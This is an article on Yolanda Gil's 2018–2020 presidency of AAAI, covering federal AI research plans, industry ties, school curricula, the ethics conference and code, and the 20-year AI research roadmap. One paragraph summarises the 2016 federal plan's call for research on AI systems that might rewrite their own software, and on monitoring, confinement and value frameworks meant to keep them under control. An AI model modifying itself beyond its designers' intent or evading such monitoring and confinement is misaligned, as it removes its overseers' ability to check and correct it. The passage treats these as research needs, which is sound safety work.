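# Yolanda Gil's presidency of AAAI (elected 2016, in office 2018–2020) and agenda for the AI community

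## The office, the dates and the climate of 2016–2018

Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2018 to 2020. AAAI is a nonprofit scientific society of AI researchers, founded in 1979. It holds one of the field's leading annual conferences and smaller symposia and workshops, and it publishes a quarterly magazine and conference proceedings. Its members elected Gil in the summer of 2016, but AAAI presidents take office two years after their election. In those two years, the US government issued its first plan for AI research, a new administration took over in Washington, and the largest technology companies set up a joint body on AI. Warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had also brought newspaper coverage to the dangers of AI.

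### What AAAI is and what its president can do

AAAI's stated goals are to promote AI research and the responsible use of AI, increase public understanding, improve the training of practitioners, and guide "research planners and funders" on where the field is going. The last goal is the most relevant to Gil's term because it gives a scholarly society an ongoing reason to advise governments on what to fund.

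AAAI was small compared with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the general society for computing, which had about 100,000 members in 2016. USC put AAAI's membership at more than 4,000 in August 2016. Replying to a federal request for comment, AAAI (2018) wrote "over 3000" and still called itself the largest AI society in the world. Both figures are round and come from different offices, so they are poor evidence that membership fell.

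The president of AAAI has less power than the title suggests. Under AAAI's currently published bylaws, corporate power belongs to the Executive Council, which consists of the society's officers, twelve elected councilors and six non-voting committee chairs. The members elect four councilors each year for three-year terms. The president is the principal executive officer, who chairs Council and member meetings, supervises the society's business, signs contracts that the Council has authorised, and can create committees to study an issue if the other officers agree. Two-thirds of the Council can remove an officer for cause.

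The bylaws are not quite consistent about who chooses committee chairs. One article lets the president name the chairs of standing committees, subject to the Council's approval, but others have the Council elect the chairs of the finance, conference, symposium and publications committees. In practice the president evidently has some influence. When members later elected Steve Smith president-elect, AAAI quoted Gil recalling that she had asked him to lead the publications committee.

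Because AAAI is a charity, tax law bars it from taking any part in a political campaign and from devoting a substantial part of its activities to influencing legislation. It can still advise on research funding.

### Six years, of which two as president

The winner of the election serves two years as president-elect, two as president and two as past president. The president-elect has no fixed duties and does what the president assigns. The past president chairs the committees that nominate election candidates and select AAAI Fellows, as well as the long-range planning board. AAAI (2019) described the same six-year commitment in its call for candidates for the 2020 election, and said that members would vote in late spring and the winners would take their seats in the summer.

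AAAI's own list of past officers settles the dates. Gil's posts in the table follow from that list and the two-year rule.

| Years | President of AAAI | Gil's post |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Thomas G. Dietterich | not an officer |
| 2016–2018 | Subbarao Kambhampati | president-elect |
| 2018–2020 | Yolanda Gil | president |
| 2020–2022 | Bart Selman | past president |

The confusion over these dates probably starts with Gil's own university. *Yolanda Gil to Lead AAAI*, a notice published by USC's engineering school, USC Viterbi, on 4 August 2016, announced that AAAI had elected Gil "president" but didn't mention that she would not take office for two years. In August 2020, USC Viterbi correctly wrote that she had been president for the past two years. Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, was president between the summers of 2016 and 2018, so Gil can have had at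 most a supporting part in what AAAI did then.

### Gil's work and the statement of August 2016

Gil's research is on knowledge systems for science, software that captures what experts know and helps them with tasks too complex to automate fully. The projects have ranged from the molecular data of cancer to ancient climates, and on a personal web page Gil describes a recent focus on systems that analyse data and test hypotheses alongside scientists. Stanford HAI's *Yolanda Gil (Chair-Elect)* records that Gil also started and led a group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, and that the group's work resulted in a widely used standard for provenance. Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. Gil sat on AAAI's Council until 2006 and chaired ACM's special interest group on AI from 2010 to 2016. ACM made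 Gil a Fellow in December 2016, citing the use of AI in support of science and "service to the community", according to USC Viterbi's *Yolanda Gil Named ACM Fellow* (2016).

The closest thing to a programme from the time of the election is a few sentences in the August 2016 notice. Gil called it an exciting time, citing AI's presence in Siri, self-driving cars and scientific discovery. Gil saw AAAI as the leading forum for coordinating a growing list of community activities, especially as high school and college students joined in. Gil added that researchers had "a strong responsibility" to design systems that show and encourage "ethical and responsible behaviors".

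The idea of coordination fits Gil's earlier work bringing competing groups together around a web standard. Her remark about ethics was largely in line with AAAI's stated purpose, which includes promoting the responsible use of AI. She added an emphasis on design, placing the duty on the people who build a system, before anyone uses it. She named no particular danger and proposed no project, but a university press notice would rarely include either, and it would be a mistake to read her later presidency into it.

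### The federal plan of October 2016

Ten weeks after that notice, the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The Council coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The Obama administration had announced a new subcommittee on machine learning and AI that spring, and in June the subcommittee ordered a plan for federally funded research. A task force led by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, wrote the plan.

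The task force argued for public funding on economic grounds. It expected companies to keep investing heavily in AI, but said they tend to neglect work whose benefits they cannot keep for themselves or whose profits are far off. It concluded that government should pay for long-term research and for uses with no large consumer market, such as public health or criminal justice. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, but no working group was devoted to coordinating it.

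The plan has seven strategies:

1. Invest in AI research for the long term.
2. Develop ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure.
5. Build shared public datasets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Find out what workforce AI research needs.

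The task force also recommended a framework for coordinating the investments and a study of how to sustain the research workforce. It set objectives for the executive branch as a whole, but it did not set a research agenda for any single agency or make policy on the use of AI. That left an opening for a society of researchers to say which problems should come first. The 20-year roadmap that Gil later co-chaired took up that kind of work.

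The fourth strategy is more adventurous than the rest. Most of it concerns familiar engineering worries: systems that meet conditions nobody tested, systems whose reasoning users cannot inspect, attackers who corrupt the training data. It also covers what the task force called goal misspecification, where the goal a programmer writes down differs from the goal the programmer had in mind. Then comes a paragraph on the long term. AI systems might one day rewrite their own software in substantial ways, the task force wrote, and it wanted research on four safeguards:

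- monitoring that checks whether a system still behaves as its designers intended
- confinement of a system during evaluation
- methods by which a system can infer what its users value
- frameworks of values that provably survive self-modification

Although this is only one paragraph in a document of some forty pages, it put a scenario that many people considered science fiction on a list of federal research needs. On safety, the task force cited, among other works, a 2015 article by Dietterich and Eric Horvitz on the rise of concerns about AI. Dietterich was AAAI's president when it appeared, and Horvitz had held the office from 2007 to 2009.

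### The new administration

Donald Trump took office three months after the plan came out. In August 2017, the budget director and Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, sent agencies a memorandum telling them to prioritize machine learning and autonomous systems. This was the earliest step on AI that the new White House later cited. In February 2018, the president's budget request for 2019 became the first to name AI as a research priority. The administration advertised this as historic, although the 2016 plan had already ranked AI research among the nation's needs.

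On 10 May 2018, a few weeks before Gil became president, the White House hosted more than 100 officials, academics and business leaders at a summit on AI and American industry. There, Kratsios announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of the government's most senior research officials, to align the agencies' priorities. AIwire's *U.S. Forms AI Brain Trust* (2018) discussed the move in the context of calls for a national strategy at a time when China and other countries were spending heavily.

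The tone differed sharply from that of 2016. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) reproduces the speech, in which Kratsios argued that often the best thing government could do was "get out of the way". He said the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and that uncertainty about AI's effects was no excuse for intervening early. He accepted that some job losses were inevitable and offered apprenticeships and retraining in response. He was arguing against regulation, however, and his argument gives no reason to oppose funding safety research.

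Research funding was growing. According to a White House fact sheet from the time of the summit, unclassified federal spending on AI had risen by over 40 percent since 2015. Spending that year was $1.1 billion, which implies a new total of over $1.5 billion. Because the count starts in 2015, part of the increase came under the previous administration.

The new administration kept the 2016 plan and in August 2018 told the Select Committee on AI to refresh it. The committee asked the public for comments. Gil, by then AAAI president, and Kambhampati, by then past president, prepared AAAI's reply that October in coordination with the AAAI Council's committee on government relations. The Select Committee's 2019 update kept all seven strategies and added an eighth. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*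 still carried text from 2016, under a third U.S. president. When Gil took office, Washington's list of research priorities had therefore hardly changed, despite a considerable change in rhetoric.

### The companies organise

Industry acted shortly before the government did. On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that would formulate best practices and advance public understanding. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) explained that DeepMind took part because it believed AI would fulfil its promise only with public engagement and open discussion of its ethics, as well as good algorithms. The founders said they would not use the partnership for lobbying, at least for the moment, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*.

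A group of companies drafting good practice for themselves invites suspicion, and the founders of the Partnership on AI tried to address it through the make-up of the board. According to the Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions*, six directors from outside industry joined in 2017, by which time Apple was also a member. The bylaws require equal numbers of company and not-for-profit directors, which balances the votes but does not by itself oblige any company to follow the board's recommendations.

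People from AAAI were involved in the venture from the start. Conn (2016) reported in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* that Horvitz, by then at Microsoft, was one of its first two chairs. Francesca Rossi of IBM, another early leader, finished her term on AAAI's Council that year and became the society's president in 2022. Kambhampati joined the board while president of AAAI. In its 2018 reply to the government, AAAI called itself a founding member. That description is generous, since six companies established the venture, but AAAI's tie to it was certainly older than Gil's presidency.

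### How AAAI's president answered the alarm

In *ASU professor*, an ASU News interview from midway through the 2016–2018 term and so from about 2017, Kambhampati was first asked why interest in AI had exploded. He said that people now carried the technology in their phones, which could listen, talk back and recognise images. Few if any technology companies had mentioned AI in their financial reports in 2008, but about 300 major companies now did.

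Kambhampati said the fears began with Musk, who spoke of losing sleep over superintelligent machines more powerful than people, and spread when Hawking joined in. In Kambhampati's view, such talk from influential people was bound to worry the public. This is one insider's impression, unsupported by a survey, and explaining the fear by the fame of those who voiced it does not show that they were wrong. Asked about the prospect of such machines, Kambhampati did not share "such a pessimistic view", expected AI to do much good, and urged people to stay "vigilant" and work against unintended consequences. Kambhampati said AAAI and the Partnership shared that goal.

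Kambhampati gave no reason to think that machines could not one day overpower people. A year earlier, the federal task force had been more willing to consider the possibility, at least as a subject for research.

Kambhampati was much more worried about work and inequality in the same interview. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, had written that AI would free people for creative pursuits, and Kambhampati thought this too optimistic. New technology had created jobs as well as destroying them in the past, but he saw no guarantee that it would do so again. Truck drivers, radiologists and paralegals were all at risk. AI could also worsen existing problems, including bias, the concentration of wealth and social alienation. He said that how society should reorganise itself in response was "quite an open question", and that society at large had to help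 settle it because AI experts and companies could not do so alone.

Kambhampati said researchers could choose to build systems that add to what people can do, and avoid building systems meant to replace them. His own laboratory worked on such "human-aware" AI, and Gil's research on helping scientists with tasks they cannot fully delegate had a similar aim. The two AAAI presidents from 2016 to 2020 thus both had professional reasons to see AI as a partner for human experts. By the time Gil succeeded Kambhampati in the summer of 2018, AAAI and ACM had held their first conference on AI, ethics and society.

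## What AAAI did under Gil: industry, membership, schools and ethics

Shortly after Gil took office in 2018, an interviewer from the technology magazine PCMag asked for her three main objectives at AAAI. In the text republished by Fox News, Gil replied that, "at least initially", she saw the job as listening to what the community wanted, then named stronger links with industry, a more diverse membership and new programmes for schools. Asked about the focus on AI and ethics that Kambhampati had launched, she said AAAI would continue it through 2019.

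In the interview, Gil explained why she had accepted the presidency in almost the same words as in the August 2016 notice, but her list of aims was new. Because she drew it up herself, it is a fair standard for judging the two years that followed. Several of the programmes that match those aims had already begun under Kambhampati.

### Listening to the members

On 28 January 2019, during its annual conference in Honolulu, AAAI held a town hall on the 20-year research roadmap that Gil was co-chairing. A "Blue Ribbon Panel" followed in March. One result was the President's Fellows Advisory Board, a group of about twenty people whose working groups would write white papers for the president. The papers might address whether AAAI was a scientific society, a professional body or both, whether it was American or international, and what should happen to its conference. In November 2019, more than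 halfway through Gil's term, the Council still described these as topics the board might consider.

According to the Council's minutes of 26 November 2019, AAAI held $12.5 million in reserve and could, by its usual practice, spend $375,000 to $500,000 of that a year. Gil said many projects deserved support and suggested that committees submit proposals within a month for the Council to vote on. Ideas under consideration included scholarships, diversity programmes and a communications professional.

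The Council had been thinking about communications for at least a year. According to minutes that AAAI published in December 2018, it discussed a proposal for training workshops, which turned out to be more about explaining science to the media and the public than about giving technical talks. The proposal therefore became a way for Council members and other key people to get pointers on talking to journalists about AI. This was a modest response to the public alarm that Kambhampati had described.

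### Industry

Gil told PCMag that the AAAI conference had traditionally been very academic. Plenty of people from companies attended, but she wanted corporate research laboratories to have a larger presence, especially now that many professors spent time in industry.

AAAI already had a similar programme. Its announcement *AI in Practice*, for the February 2017 conference in San Francisco, describes a day of invited talks on AI's commercial successes and promising new technologies. All nine speakers worked at companies, including Baidu, Google, Amazon and Facebook. Evgeniy Gabrilovich of Google and Vanja Josifovski of Pinterest chaired the day. Gil was president-elect at the time, and there is no sign that she was involved.

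AI in Practice returned during her presidency, with an edition on healthcare in New York on 12 February 2020. AAAI called it the second edition, so if it was counting from 2017, the programme had lapsed for two years. Gabrilovich, by then at Google Health, organised it with Ashish Jha of the Harvard School of Public Health. AAAI wanted people from computer science, ethics, medicine and public health to exchange ideas there. The keynote speakers were Vivian Lee of Verily, a health company owned by Google's parent company, and Aneesh Chopra, who had been the US government's first chief technology officer and by then ran a health-data company. Google, Facebook and Microsoft supplied a panel, but other speakers came from Harvard Medical School, MIT and Boston Children's Hospital.

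With that line-up, the 2020 edition served another aim Gil had mentioned, bringing in professionals from other fields, at least as much as it served industrial laboratories. AAAI ran the programme again in February 2022, after Gil's term had ended, as a series of panels, several of them on health.

Other ties with companies grew more gradually. AAAI runs a job fair with SIGAI, ACM's special interest group on AI. In early 2018, its third year, the fair drew 21 employers, according to the *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018) in SIGAI's newsletter, AI Matters. For 2020 AAAI promised more than 25 companies. But a job fair measures demand for recruits, which is a poor guide to how much research the companies brought to the conference.

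Squirrel AI, a Chinese education company, agreed to fund an annual $1 million prize for uses of AI that benefit humanity. Gil reported to the Council on the negotiations in November 2019, when the parties had not yet settled a financial guarantee. AAAI issued its first call for nominations the following spring and planned to present the prize in February 2021, after Gil's term ended.

At the November meeting, David Smith, who reported on the society's finances, also presented a conflict-of-interest policy. It covered financial and professional ties and required officers and councilors to disclose a conflict only when a discussion might touch on it. The policy was a response to a question on AAAI's federal tax return, but the society also had good reason to want one because it was seeking closer relations with companies.

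### Membership and the 2020 conference

AAAI's diversity initiative centred on the February 2020 conference in New York. It attracted twelve proposals, and Maria Gini told the Council in November 2019 which ones AAAI had selected. They included:

- mentoring for students from underserved groups
- an introduction to AI for girls in high school
- lunches for Black in AI and LatinX in AI, two networks of researchers
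- a session in which hearing participants tried to explain computer science to deaf participants in sign language
- a "hackfest" to calculate how diverse the leading AI conferences were by gender, geography and the mix of academia and industry

The selection also included a women's mentoring breakfast, which AAAI had been holding for several years. Visa agreed to pay for two women to attend the conference, at $2,500 each. In the record, Gil thanked Gini and encouraged other committees to send her proposals throughout the year.

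AAAI also offered free childcare at the conference hotel for most of the six days. Places were limited, and parents paid only for meals. This was probably the most practical of the measures, since it helped anyone who could not otherwise leave home for a week.

The first AAAI Undergraduate Consortium, modeled on AAAI's existing consortium for doctoral students, met on 7 February 2020. Undergraduates presented their work and got feedback on it, met possible graduate advisers, and heard about the advantages and drawbacks of graduate study in AI. They could also show their work at one of the conference's poster sessions. Jim Boerkoel and Memo Ergezer launched the consortium and had received over 70 submissions by November 2019.

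Gil had told PCMag that she wanted to diversify the membership "strongly". This is harder than running a diverse conference, because people can attend a lunch or present a poster without joining AAAI or staying in it. The Council's minutes include the number of proposals and submissions but no breakdown of members by background, so they cannot show whether the membership changed.

### AI in schools

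When Gil said she wanted to launch initiatives for K-12 (kindergarten through high school), AAAI's main one was already under way. On 15 May 2018, a few weeks before she became president, AAAI announced that it had formed a working group with the Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA) to write national guidelines for teaching AI. David Touretzky, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, led the group. Gil backed the project publicly from the beginning, when she and Kambhampati, then president, jointly announced a workshop on the subject for that October.

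The project, AI4K12, was needed because American teachers who wanted to cover AI had little guidance, and most had no background in the field. Touretzky, Gardner-McCune and colleagues pointed out in *Envisioning AI for K-12*, a paper for AAAI's 2019 conference, that CSTA's 2017 computing standards had just two sentences on AI, both for the last two years of high school. China, by contrast, had made AI a required subject for all high school students.

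The working group organised its guidelines around five "big ideas" and four grade bands: kindergarten to grade 2, grades 3–5, grades 6–8 and grades 9–12. Pupils study every idea in every band, in increasing depth. The table shows the first and last bands from the 2019 draft.

| Big idea | Kindergarten to grade 2 | Grades 9–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers perceive the world using sensors | Talk to a voice assistant and try out machine vision | Demonstrate the limits of machine perception |
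| Agents keep representations of the world and reason with them | Draw a simple representation on paper | Program a simple inference algorithm |
| Computers can learn from data | Have a computer learn to recognise a face or gesture | Train a neural network with an interactive tool |
| Interacting comfortably with people is hard for AI agents | Describe the requests an assistant understands | Build a chatbot |
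| AI can affect society for good and ill | Name ways AI contributes to daily life | Assess the ethical questions a new technology raises |

To study how computers learn from data, pupils in grades 3–5 modify a program that recognises objects. In grades 6–8, they measure how well a trained system handles new examples and learn how biased data can distort its results. To study AI's effects on society, pupils in grades 3–5 might consider that self-driving cars would help people who cannot drive but could put taxi drivers out of work.

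Parts of the draft aged quickly. Pupils were to learn that computers lacked the conversational abilities of even a child, and nine-year-olds were expected to tell a chatbot from a person. Large language models have made both outdated. The group had already reworded the fourth idea by the end of 2019 to say that agents need many kinds of knowledge to interact naturally with people. The broader framework has lasted better because it rests on concepts such as representation and training data, which do not depend on what any one product can do.

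Touretzky and colleagues decided that AI4K12 would set guidelines for other people's curricula and keep an online directory of teaching materials, rather than write its own curriculum. This was sensible for a small volunteer group, but it makes the project's influence hard to trace, because a school can use a curriculum that follows the guidelines without dealing with AI4K12.

Funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF) arrived in March 2019, according to AI4K12, and a poster of the five ideas followed in April. In *A Year in K–12 AI Education*, Touretzky, Gardner-McCune and colleagues (2019) said the group's main task was now to chart what pupils should learn about each idea in each grade band, which they hoped to finish by mid-2020. The group released draft guidelines on perception for public comment in May 2020, near the end of Gil's term, and on learning that November.

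There is little evidence of the project's reach. About 120 people came to an AI4K12 breakfast at CSTA's conference in July 2018. By September 2019 more than 560 teachers had completed a course on AI, but it belonged to the International Society for Technology in Education, not AI4K12. In 2021 AI4K12 publicised several states' plans to teach AI. It won an educator award from AAAI in 2022, but AAAI is one of its two sponsors, so the award was not independent recognition. The project's public list of milestones runs to October 2025 but gives no count of schools or pupils, and the same page still describes national guidelines as something the initiative "will eventually" produce. AI4K12 has lasted more than seven years and gave teachers a shared outline of the subject where they had almost nothing, but the number of children who have learned about AI because of it is unknown.

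AAAI also formed an alliance with Technovation, an education organisation that was recruiting mentors from industry to spend twelve weeks helping students apply AI to a problem in their own community. AAAI let Technovation use its name and agreed to help find volunteers. Eric Eaton, who reported on education, described the arrangement to the Council in November 2019, so this programme, unlike AI4K12, seems to date from Gil's presidency.

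### The conference on AI, ethics and society

Gil had promised continuity on ethics. She told PCMag that researchers needed to consider ethics at every level, from building systems that respond ethically to events to understanding when a system could do harm. She said the AI community should take the lead "rather than letting circumstances shape AI".

AAAI addressed ethics through the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). AAAI's *Fall News from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) announced the conference while Kambhampati was president. The organisers listed their concerns as value alignment (getting a system to pursue what people actually want), the handling of data, bias, regulation and job losses. They argued that computer scientists could not deal with these alone and invited philosophers, lawyers, economists and others to submit papers.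 Francesca Rossi was the contact for the conference.

The first AIES, held in New Orleans in February 2018, sold out with over 300 people. Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei described it in AI Matters. The conference opened in a full auditorium at Tulane University with a panel on the arrival and consequences of superhuman intelligence. Most of the programme covered more immediate issues: how a self-driving car with failed brakes should choose between victims, bias in machine learning, and the use of algorithms in criminal justice. Kuipers compared the conference with his first international AI conference, in 1973. He found both inspiring, and thought the papers at both were "all over the place", often with little connection to one another.

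SIGAI helped to start the conference and did much to fund and organise its student programme, which had more than 70 applicants for 20 places. Gil chaired SIGAI until 2016, and the *ACM SIGAI Activity Report* (Koenig, Das and colleagues, 2019) still listed her among its officers as past chair. She therefore had ties to both parent organisations, although Rossi is more prominent in the record of how AIES began.

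Gil took part in the second conference, in Honolulu in January 2019. The programme, AAAI/ACM's *The Second AAAI / ACM Annual Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2019), lists her on the opening evening's panel on responsible AI with Rossi, the philosopher Huw Price and Dekai Wu. The unusual mix of sponsors included Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM Research and the NSF, as well as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, two groups concerned with AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Corporate sponsorship of a conference on the ethics of corporate products raises the same doubts as the Partnership on AI did.

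The third AIES took place in New York in February 2020. AAAI's announcement reused nearly the same paragraph as in 2017 and, in one sentence, mistakenly called the conference the second. The conference was evidently routine by then, and AAAI still lists it among its events in 2026. Gil continued a conference that others had started, as she had said she would.

### The code of ethics

The Executive Council adopted the AAAI Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct on 28 January 2019, the same day as the town hall in Honolulu. AAAI adapted it from ACM's code and credits the ACM task force that developed the original. According to a blog post by ACM SIGAI, ACM had planned to announce an updated version of its own code on 17 July 2018.

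The adaptation is light. It replaces "computing professional" with "AI professional" in most places, although the first principle still describes all people as "stakeholders in computing". The code has four parts: general principles (such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy), professional duties, duties of leaders, and compliance. If leaders fail to act on a system's dangers, an AI professional may need to "blow the whistle", but should first assess the situation carefully, because misguided reports can also do harm.

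Rule 2.5 is the most relevant to AI. It calls for extraordinary care "to identify and mitigate potential risks" in systems that use machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, someone must reassess them frequently "as the system evolves in use, or it should not be deployed". This is demanding if read strictly, since many machine-learning systems behave unpredictably once the public starts using them. However, ACM's code has the same wording, so AAAI did not originate its strongest rule on AI.

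In minutes that AAAI published in December 2018, the Council warned that the draft could have "wide-reaching implications" for areas of law such as privacy and intellectual property, and suggested a review by a specialist in nonprofit organisations. The document is called a "Code of Conduct" in the minutes, a name AAAI also uses for its separate rules on behaviour at events, but it was very likely the draft ethics code, because that code covers privacy and intellectual property.

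Under the code, members who see a breach should consider reporting it, and the Council or a committee it appoints may review the report and suspend or expel the offender. But in November 2019, ten months after adopting the code, AAAI had no working procedure for doing this. Ayanna Howard was still asking for volunteers for the ethics committee, which would look at how to handle reported violations. Smith told the Council that someone had started a document setting out a review process, but that the organisation had considered enforcement "too onerous". Howard hoped to continue the discussion.

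AAAI did punish misconduct that winter, through its conference. Rossi, the general chair, reported plagiarism, papers sent to two places at once and suspected collusion, and the programme chairs rejected some papers outright. Organisers can check for such offences using the submitted papers. Judging whether a member took enough care before deploying a machine-learning system would require access to the system and probably to an employer's records, which a society of a few thousand members would struggle to obtain. AAAI is not publicly known to have disciplined anyone under rule 2.5. The code may still have influenced members who read it, which is an aim stated in its preamble, but that influence would be hard to detect.

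## How the presidency led to the 20-year research roadmap

The largest project of Gil's presidency began outside AAAI. In the summer of 2018 the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a body of the Computing Research Association that organises research agendas with NSF money, decided that AI needed a research roadmap like the 2009 robotics roadmap. CCC then enlisted AAAI as a partner, according to Douglas (2020) in *CCC @ AAAS 2020*. Gil and Selman (2019) also wrote in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* that CCC had approached AAAI's leadership.

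That approach is why the presidency mattered. Gil, as AAAI president, and Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist and the president-elect, became the co-chairs. AAAI could also offer its annual conference as a place to test a draft, and its stated goals already included guiding research funders. Gil had been lead author of a research agenda for AI in the geosciences, so CCC might have wanted her even if she hadn't been president. But *A Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (Wright, 2018), which announced the project for CCC that September, introduced her by her university and her AAAI office, though it mistakenly called her president-elect a few months after she had become president.

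### Who started it

Gil gave a different account of the roadmap's origin in the 2018 PCMag interview that Fox News republished. She said the administration at the time had "started a special study to come up with a roadmap for AI research" and that she would co-chair the study. The interviewer then called it the country's new AI strategic plan.

CCC's own records, however, indicate that CCC initiated the project. Wright described it as a CCC initiative "in support of" the administration's efforts, and the project page, Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, also describes CCC as the initiator. The government was still closely involved. NSF's computing directorate supported the work financially, and Henry Kautz, who ran the NSF division responsible for AI, helped to coordinate it. The official strategic plan was a separate document, which the Select Committee on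 AI was revising at the same time. Gil may have been simplifying this for a general audience, and PCMag had condensed the interview.

The White House had not commissioned the Roadmap and so had no duty to respond, but the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) still hoped for federal money. In 2011 the robotics roadmap had helped to launch a federal funding programme, the National Robotics Initiative, and CCC's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap Workshop 2* explicitly draws the parallel with the AI Roadmap. The same page mentions NSF's pledge to spend more on AI and a $2 billion commitment from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

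### From workshops to publication

Gil and Selman designed three workshops of two days each:

- Integrated intelligence, 14–15 November 2018, led by Marie desJardins and Ken Forbus
- Meaningful interaction, 8–9 January 2019, led by Kathy McKeown and Dan Weld
- Self-aware learning, 17–18 January 2019, led by Tom Dietterich and Fei-Fei Li

The 91 participating researchers came from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Dietterich and Kambhampati, AAAI's two previous presidents, attended. Participants discussed what AI could do for health, education, science, business and social policy, then worked out what research that would require. For each topic, they set a 20-year goal and milestones at 5, 10 and 15 years. The workshop leaders edited the resulting reports and sent them to participants for comment.

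Ten days after the last workshop, Gil and Selman presented a preliminary version of the roadmap to more than 500 people at the town hall in Honolulu. The slides, reproduced in EPIC's *A 20-Year AI Research Roadmap for the US* (2020), list "guidance for funding agencies and Congress" among the objectives. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained them from the files of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, but this does not show that the commission used them.

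CCC originally promised the Roadmap for the spring. It posted a draft executive summary on 13 March and the full 117-page draft on 13 May, which the public had 15 days to comment on. The summary published with the full draft in *Request Comments on Draft* (Wright, 2019) described the proposed research centres but did not specify their size. The executive summary in the final version of 6 August included staff numbers and separate recommendations on AI ethics and the future of work.

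### The three research priorities

Each workshop produced one of the Roadmap's research priorities. One of them, integrated intelligence, means combining abilities that researchers mostly study one at a time. Gil told Dawson in *Glimpsing into the Future of AI*, an interview for USC's Information Sciences Institute, that robots could vacuum and AI systems could talk, but that making such abilities work together was very hard. This priority also covers adapting a general system to one person or organisation, and building open stores of knowledge that machines can use.

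Meaningful interaction means people and machines working together through speech, gesture and emotional cues, with users able to correct the systems' behaviour directly. Gil pointed out that people forgave the assistants of 2019 for misunderstanding them because nothing depended on the conversation. Self-aware learning would help a system detect the limits of what it has learned, so it might hold back after seeing too few examples.

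One part of self-aware learning, the measurement of uncertainty, shows how the milestones work. A machine-learning system can be extremely confident and still be wrong. The risk grows under what researchers call data shift, when the cases a system meets differ from those it learned from. A system trained on patients at a university hospital might go into use at a veterans' hospital, for example, or encounter a disease that was missing from its training data. Gil and Selman wrote that essentially no methods existed for measuring uncertainty beyond the simplest settings. The participants proposed these steps:

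| Time | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 5 years | Researchers understand the main sources of error in data and models, and can measure uncertainty in basic cases of data shift |
| 10 years | Algorithms detect most kinds of flawed data and compensate where possible; measures of uncertainty cover all data shift and some errors in how people framed the problem |
| 15 years | Algorithms detect and adapt to many errors of framing |
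| By 2040 | Every AI system keeps a model of its own competence and uncertainty, and can tell when it will stop being reliable |

The sequence sensibly moves from flawed data to flawed assumptions. A system can compare new data with old, but the data may not show that the system's designers framed the problem wrongly.

Such milestones are hard to score because there is no agreed test for whether researchers "understand" the sources of error. One of the more concrete milestones was to create, within 15 years, a system that could read a textbook, work the exercises and prepare new teaching materials. Language models could do all three by 2026, about eight years early. They also learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from raw text, which weakens the case for the large, carefully structured knowledge stores that the Roadmap strongly emphasized.

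### What the Roadmap asked for

Gil and Selman called for a "National AI Infrastructure" with four parts. They put sizes on two of them.

| Part | Purpose | Size of each |
|---|---|---|
| National AI research centres | Long-term work on a broad theme by several universities | About 100 faculty, 50 visiting fellows, 200 engineers and 500 students; about $100 million a year for at least ten years |
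| Mission-driven laboratories | Developing and testing AI in real settings such as hospitals, homes and schools | About 50 permanent researchers, 50 visitors, 100–200 engineers and 100 specialists in the field concerned; about $100 million a year for several decades, plus operating costs |
| Open platforms and resources | Shared data, software, knowledge stores and places to test systems | No figure |
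| Community-driven challenges | Recurring contests whose rules researchers update as the field advances | No figure |

The model for the contests was RoboCup, in which teams of robots play football and the entrants help rewrite the rules each year. Gil and Selman thought one-off competitions with million-dollar prizes tended to produce solutions that worked only for the specific task.

No existing American AI research centre matched those proposed. Gil and Selman cited the privately funded Allen Institute for AI as a smaller example, with just over 40 senior researchers and about 60 support staff. The plan looks less extravagant when compared with spending in the physical sciences, where the SLAC accelerator laboratory at Stanford had an annual budget of over $430 million. Gil and Selman did not set the number of centres, but one for each research priority would have cost $300 million a year,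 roughly a fifth of government spending on unclassified AI research in 2018.

A second group of recommendations concerned people. It included AI curricula from kindergarten up (work that AI4K12 had already begun), fellowships to keep researchers in universities, and courses in AI ethics and safety engineering. Gil and Selman also wanted community colleges and retraining schemes to produce technicians to prepare data and maintain systems. Finally, they asked the government to increase its existing research grants, not cut them to pay for the new institutions.

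### The case for spending on this scale

Since the mid-1980s, short grants to small university laboratories had paid for most fundamental AI research in the United States. Gil and Selman thought that these grants suited narrow problems but that combining many abilities in one system took large teams, shared software and years of steady support. Companies had such resources but kept much of their data private and concentrated on products they could sell soon. Gil and Selman therefore concluded, much as the federal task force had in 2016, that government should pay for the long-term work.

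They cited other sciences as evidence that big public projects pay off. The Human Genome Project cost $2.7 billion and drove major advances in biomedicine, and LIGO, a $1.1 billion observatory, detected gravitational waves. Gil told Dawson that without investment "at that level" it would take a very long time to reach the next level of AI. She wanted the large projects to supplement individual grants, not replace them. They also argued for patience, because speech recognition took about four decades of research, mostly in universities, before it was ready for the market. Gil had used the same example with PCMag.

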